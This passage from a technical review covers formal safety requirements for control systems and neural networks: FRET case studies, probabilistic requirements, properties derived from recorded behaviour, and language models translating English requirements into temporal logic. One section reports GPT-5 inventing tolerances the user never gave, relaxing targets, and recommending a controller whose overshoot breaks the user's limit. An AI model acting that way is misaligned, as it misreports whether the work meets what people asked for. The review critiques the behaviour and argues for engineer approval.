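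Kind 2 could not settle every formalized requirement. Of the 64 it analysed, it proved 23, found counterexamples to 23 and left 18 undecided. Some of the counterexamples were spurious. The team had replaced the cosine with an unknown value between −1 and 1 to handle trigonometry, and one counterexample relied on the cosine of 0 being 0 rather than 1.

One of the ten problems is a small neural network with two inputs, two hidden layers and one output. It is a predictor rather than a controller, and it should reproduce a table of reference values. The team formalized all four of its requirements, including this one:

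> NN shall for 200 sec satisfy (x = xt & y = yt => AbsoluteErrorZtMinusZ ≤ 0.01)

The property is that whenever the inputs match an entry in the table, the output is within 0.01 of the table's value. Neither Kind 2 nor Simulink Design Verifier returned an answer to any of the four questions. The time limit for Kind 2 was two hours per problem.

A model checker was probably the wrong tool for the requirement above. The condition fixes both inputs, so an engineer could check the requirement by running the network once for each table entry. The requirement also doesn't restrict the output for inputs between the entries. A property for a network verifier would cover a range of inputs and would not need "for 200 sec", because this network's output depends only on its current inputs. The generated code counts 200 steps, which equals 200 seconds only if the model runs once per second.

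The four later case studies cover an aircraft engine, a lung ventilator, an inspection rover and a robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages. The team captured every requirement in FRET for three of them, and 121 of 142 for the ventilator. FRETish has no "for every", so the team needed naming conventions to cover all the engine's sensors. FRETish also didn't allow a mode as a response, which made "in start-up mode, switch to self-test mode" awkward to write. For the engine, the team had trouble attaching the generated code to the industrial partner's Simulink model, apparently because the model was large.

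Farrell and colleagues report that the diagrams and explanations helped their partners see their systems from new perspectives. This is a favourable judgement by experienced users, but Farrell and colleagues did not measure how many mistakes the partners caught.

### Requirements with probabilities

FRET's temporal logic cannot express the safety engineer's target probabilities. This matters for learned components, because many of their requirements allow some rate of error. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Requirement Specification for Software that Learns*, analysed 770 requirements from missions and industrial projects that use AI, and reduced them to 14 patterns. Most of the requirements involve probability, often as an accuracy, an average or a confidence level.

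Two of their examples come from TaxiNet, which uses a camera and a neural network to keep an aircraft near the centre line while taxiing. One requires the aircraft to stay within a given distance of the line 95% of the time, and the other requires it never to leave the runway. How often each requirement must hold is recorded in a separate attribute rather than in its text, so someone who copies only the text makes the two requirements equally strict.

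To keep the number in the sentence, the team is adding a probability field to FRETish:

> The aircraft shall with probability < 0.001 eventually satisfy turn > prescribedDegree

FRET would translate this into PCTL, a temporal logic with probabilities, as

P_{<0.001} (F turn > prescribedDegree).

The formula limits the probability that the aircraft ever turns too far. In 2024 this was still work in progress.

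The new field leaves the percentage ambiguous. "95% of the time" could mean that 95% of taxi runs stay close to the line throughout, or that every run stays close for at least 95% of its duration, so the safety engineer has to choose. To check the formula before deployment, someone also has to supply a probabilistic model of the aircraft, the weather and the network's errors.

### Properties derived from existing behaviour

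Some networks replace conventional algorithms that have worked for years. Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, use recordings of such algorithms in place of a written specification. Their program, SpecTRA, works in four steps:

1. It divides the inputs into small cells and keeps those with enough recordings from every algorithm.
2. For each cell, it collects all the outputs that any of the algorithms chose. It drops the cell if they used every possible output, because the cell then rules nothing out.
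3. It groups neighbouring cells and draws a box around each group.
4. It turns each box into a property: for inputs in this box, the network must choose one of the recorded outputs.

SpecTRA was tested on Pensieve, a neural network that chooses among six bit rates for streamed video. SpecTRA produced 30 properties from two conventional algorithms in less than 30 seconds. One property requires Pensieve to choose one of the two lowest bit rates when only four to five seconds of video are buffered and recent downloads were slow.

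The verifier α,β-CROWN then checked three versions of Pensieve. Of the 90 results, 8 were proofs, 70 were counterexamples and 12 were timeouts. In a separate search, the team found a case where the network chose the highest bit rate even though only one four-second piece of video was buffered and the last download had been slow. One of the conventional algorithms would have chosen the lowest bit rate in that case.

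That looks like a real fault, but the number of counterexamples overstates the problem. In recorded use, the three networks broke the applicable properties in 1% to 4% of cases. One of the two conventional algorithms broke them in 13%, although SpecTRA had derived the properties partly from that algorithm's behaviour. A box can also include situations in which an algorithm did something other than what the property requires. The properties restrict only some of the network's inputs, so the verifier may combine the others in ways that never occur.

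The main objection to deriving a property from a controller's behaviour is that the property can repeat the controller's faults. Suppose an old fan controller commands 0.5 when the water is at 30 °C, where safety requires at least 0.625. A property derived from its recordings would accept the unsafe command and reject a network that commands 0.625. Chaudhary and colleagues use more than one algorithm to avoid copying the weaknesses of any single one. If recordings from a second, correct fan controller were added, the property would accept 0.625, but it would still accept 0.5, because it permits whatever either controller did.

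SpecTRA can also miss rare hazards because it drops cells with few recordings. If the water has hardly ever come close to the limit, there will be no property for temperatures near it. Chaudhary and colleagues rightly describe their properties as guidance, not strict requirements.

*AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) derives properties from labelled data with a decision tree. The tree repeatedly splits the inputs at some value, such as 0.5, until the outputs in each part are similar. Each part becomes a box with a permitted output or range of outputs.

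On data for predicting mobile-network throughput, human-written properties covered about 41% of the test cases and were right for 90% of those. AutoSpec's properties covered almost every case but were right for only 72%, so a network that predicted every test value perfectly would violate them 28% of the time. Jin and colleagues still rate AutoSpec higher, 84% against 54%, because their score counts coverage as well as correctness, but giving up correctness for coverage is a poor trade for a safety property.

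AutoSpec also calculates a statistical guarantee for each property, but it counts every case outside the property's input box as a success. A property that applies to 1% of the data and is always wrong there would score 99%. In a task with radio beams, all of AutoSpec's properties met their guaranteed accuracy on new data, although together they were right for only 43% of the cases.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or biased data can produce false properties, and add that experts make mistakes too. Both programs are most useful for suggesting questions. If a derived property shows that the old controller never ran the fan above 80%, the control engineer can find out whether the reason was a safety limit, a noise rule or that year's weather. The property belongs in the safety requirement only if the reason was a safety limit.

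### Language models as translators

A language model accepts requirements in ordinary English, so writing them takes no training, but checking the result takes more training. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had each of six models translate 15 requirements from software documents five times. They judged the 450 answers by hand, using their own formulas as a guide.

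| Model | Correct formulas |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B v1.5 | 69% |
| GPT 5-mini | 63% |

All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The kinds of error are likely to stay relevant for longer.

The hardest requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions. Only 17% of the answers were correct, and four of the six models failed in all five attempts. A typical wrong formula required the override to be available when neither condition held, but didn't forbid it when either condition held. The formula looks reasonable because it includes every part of the sentence. A majority vote among the models would not have caught the error, since most of them made it.

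The judges may have missed errors as well. All 30 answers for the first requirement counted as correct, including this one from GPT 5.2:

(f | !a) -> Xe

Here "|" means "or", "!" means "not" and X means "at the next step". The formula has no G ("at every step"), so it is wrong if the requirement was meant to hold throughout a run. Students of LTL left out G more often than anything else.

The model gave a short explanation with each answer. Newcomb and Ochoa found these explanations helpful for difficult formulas, and they also recommend a tool that draws formulas as timelines. But they did not test whether engineers without training in logic could use either aid to spot a wrong formula. They write that choosing between candidate formulas would probably take some knowledge of temporal logic. A model's explanation is also weaker evidence than FRET's, because the model can explain the requirement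 correctly and still give a formula that means something else.

Some companies can't send confidential requirements to an outside service, so they need a model that runs on their own computers. In *LTLGuard*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) tested small open models on 70 pairs of requirements and formulas. Without help, Qwen2.5-14B wrote valid LTL 95.7% of the time, but the meaning was right only 68.5% of the time. At least a quarter of its answers would therefore have passed a syntax checker despite having the wrong meaning. When the prompt described the grammar of LTL, the share with the right meaning fell to 34.2%.

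LTLGuard adds similar worked examples to the prompt, forces the output to follow the grammar, and uses a solver to look for contradictions between formulas. When it finds one, it shows the engineer which requirements conflict and prompts the model to resolve the conflict. Letting the model do this is risky if the requirements themselves conflict, as they did in the Lockheed Martin autopilot, because somebody has to decide which has priority. The solver checks only whether some run satisfies all the formulas, so it would miss the conflict between the fan's cooling rule and its night-time noise limit.

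Even a perfect translator would have to guess when the English is ambiguous. Andresel and colleagues give the example "every request is followed by a grant", which could mean any of these:

- G (request → grant): in the same step.
- G (request → X grant): in the next step.
- G (request → X F grant): at some later step.

They keep an engineer in the process because such a sentence has no reference answer. For the same reason, the accuracy figures have limited meaning, since each depends on the reading the judges preferred.

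*A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) reviews 35 papers and concludes that language models are more reliable with single assertions than with complete specifications. This is encouraging for short conditions like the one on the fan command. But the tests by Newcomb and Ochoa and by Andresel and colleagues cover only LTL. Good scores on them don't show that a model can correctly handle the deadlines in seconds that STL adds, or the units, scaling and negation that a query for a network verifier adds.

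### Numbers that the user never gave

A language model can also change a requirement before anyone writes a formula. In *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), language models interpret a user's request, a numerical solver designs a conventional linear controller, and a program tests the result. If the controller misses a target, a model revises the specification and the solver tries again.

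In their detailed example, GPT-5 turned the user's request into these targets:

| Quantity | User's request | Tolerance that GPT-5 recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Settling time | 16 s, with 2 s tolerance | 2 s |
| Overshoot | Less than 10% | 5 percentage points |
| Amplification of disturbances | Less than 20 | 2 |

The user had asked for a tolerance only on the settling time. GPT-5 added the other two tolerances, so someone reading the recorded specification could think a 15% overshoot is acceptable.

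Other numbers come from the model's instructions. "Fast" means a settling time of two to three seconds, and "smooth" means an overshoot of 5% to 10%, for every plant. Three seconds may suit a motor, but a cooling tower can't change its water temperature that quickly. The model also has instructions to relax targets that the controller fails to meet, by up to 40% in late rounds.

After six designs, the overshoot had fallen from 93.9% to 34.2%, still more than three times the limit. GPT-5 correctly explained that the design method could not control overshoot directly, and recommended accepting the controller. Li and colleagues report that all 14 test problems converged within six rounds, but their definition of convergence covers only the targets the program enforces, which don't include overshoot. The mathematical guarantee on disturbances still holds, but it doesn't cover overshoot, which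 the user had marked as high priority.

In this design, the same program interprets the requirement, tests the controller and relaxes the targets. A team that uses language models should separate these tasks. The model can propose a number, but it should mark the number as its own proposal, and the engineer responsible for the requirement should approve it before the solver runs. The team should keep the original request unchanged and test the controller against it at the end.

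### Can safety and control engineers work without the expert?

Fink and colleagues, who described the three-person process at CERN, would like a tool that safety and control engineers can use directly. It would remove a handover in which the requirement could be misunderstood, and it would help teams that have no formal-methods expert. The Lockheed Martin results make this plausible, since seven patterns covered nearly all the requirements. Giannakopoulou and colleagues report that developers on a NASA mission needed help with FRETish at first but soon became effective because their requirements followed recurring patterns.

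However, all of these teams had help from experts. In the Lockheed Martin study, a requirements expert helped write the requirements in FRETish and interpreted the counterexamples, and a verification expert ran the analysis. The people who built FRET helped the NASA developers.

Much of the expert's work also has little to do with wording. The expert has to know whether a tool's "proved" result is an actual proof, find a certificate when the requirement has no time limit, and notice when a box-shaped query has made the condition stricter. FRET and language models don't remove these tasks. If anything, language models make the expert's review more important, because they produce plausible formulas faster than anyone can check them.

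An experiment could show how much of that review engineers can take over. Researchers could put errors into some of the formulas for a plant's requirements, then give control engineers who know the plant each requirement with its formula and an explanation. The share of wrong formulas that the engineers approve would matter more than the share of requirements that a model translates correctly. If a model gets 83% of formulas right and the engineers catch half of the errors, 8.5% of the requirements would still have a wrong formula.

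For now, a team can reduce the expert's workload by using templates for recurring requirements, such as a minimum fan command over a range of temperatures. The expert prepares a template that handles scaling and negation, and tests it on controllers known to be good or bad. The control engineer then fills in the temperatures and commands, and tries a few runs on either side of the limit. The expert should still review any property that doesn't fit a tested template, any formula from a language model, and any verdict that will go into the safety case.
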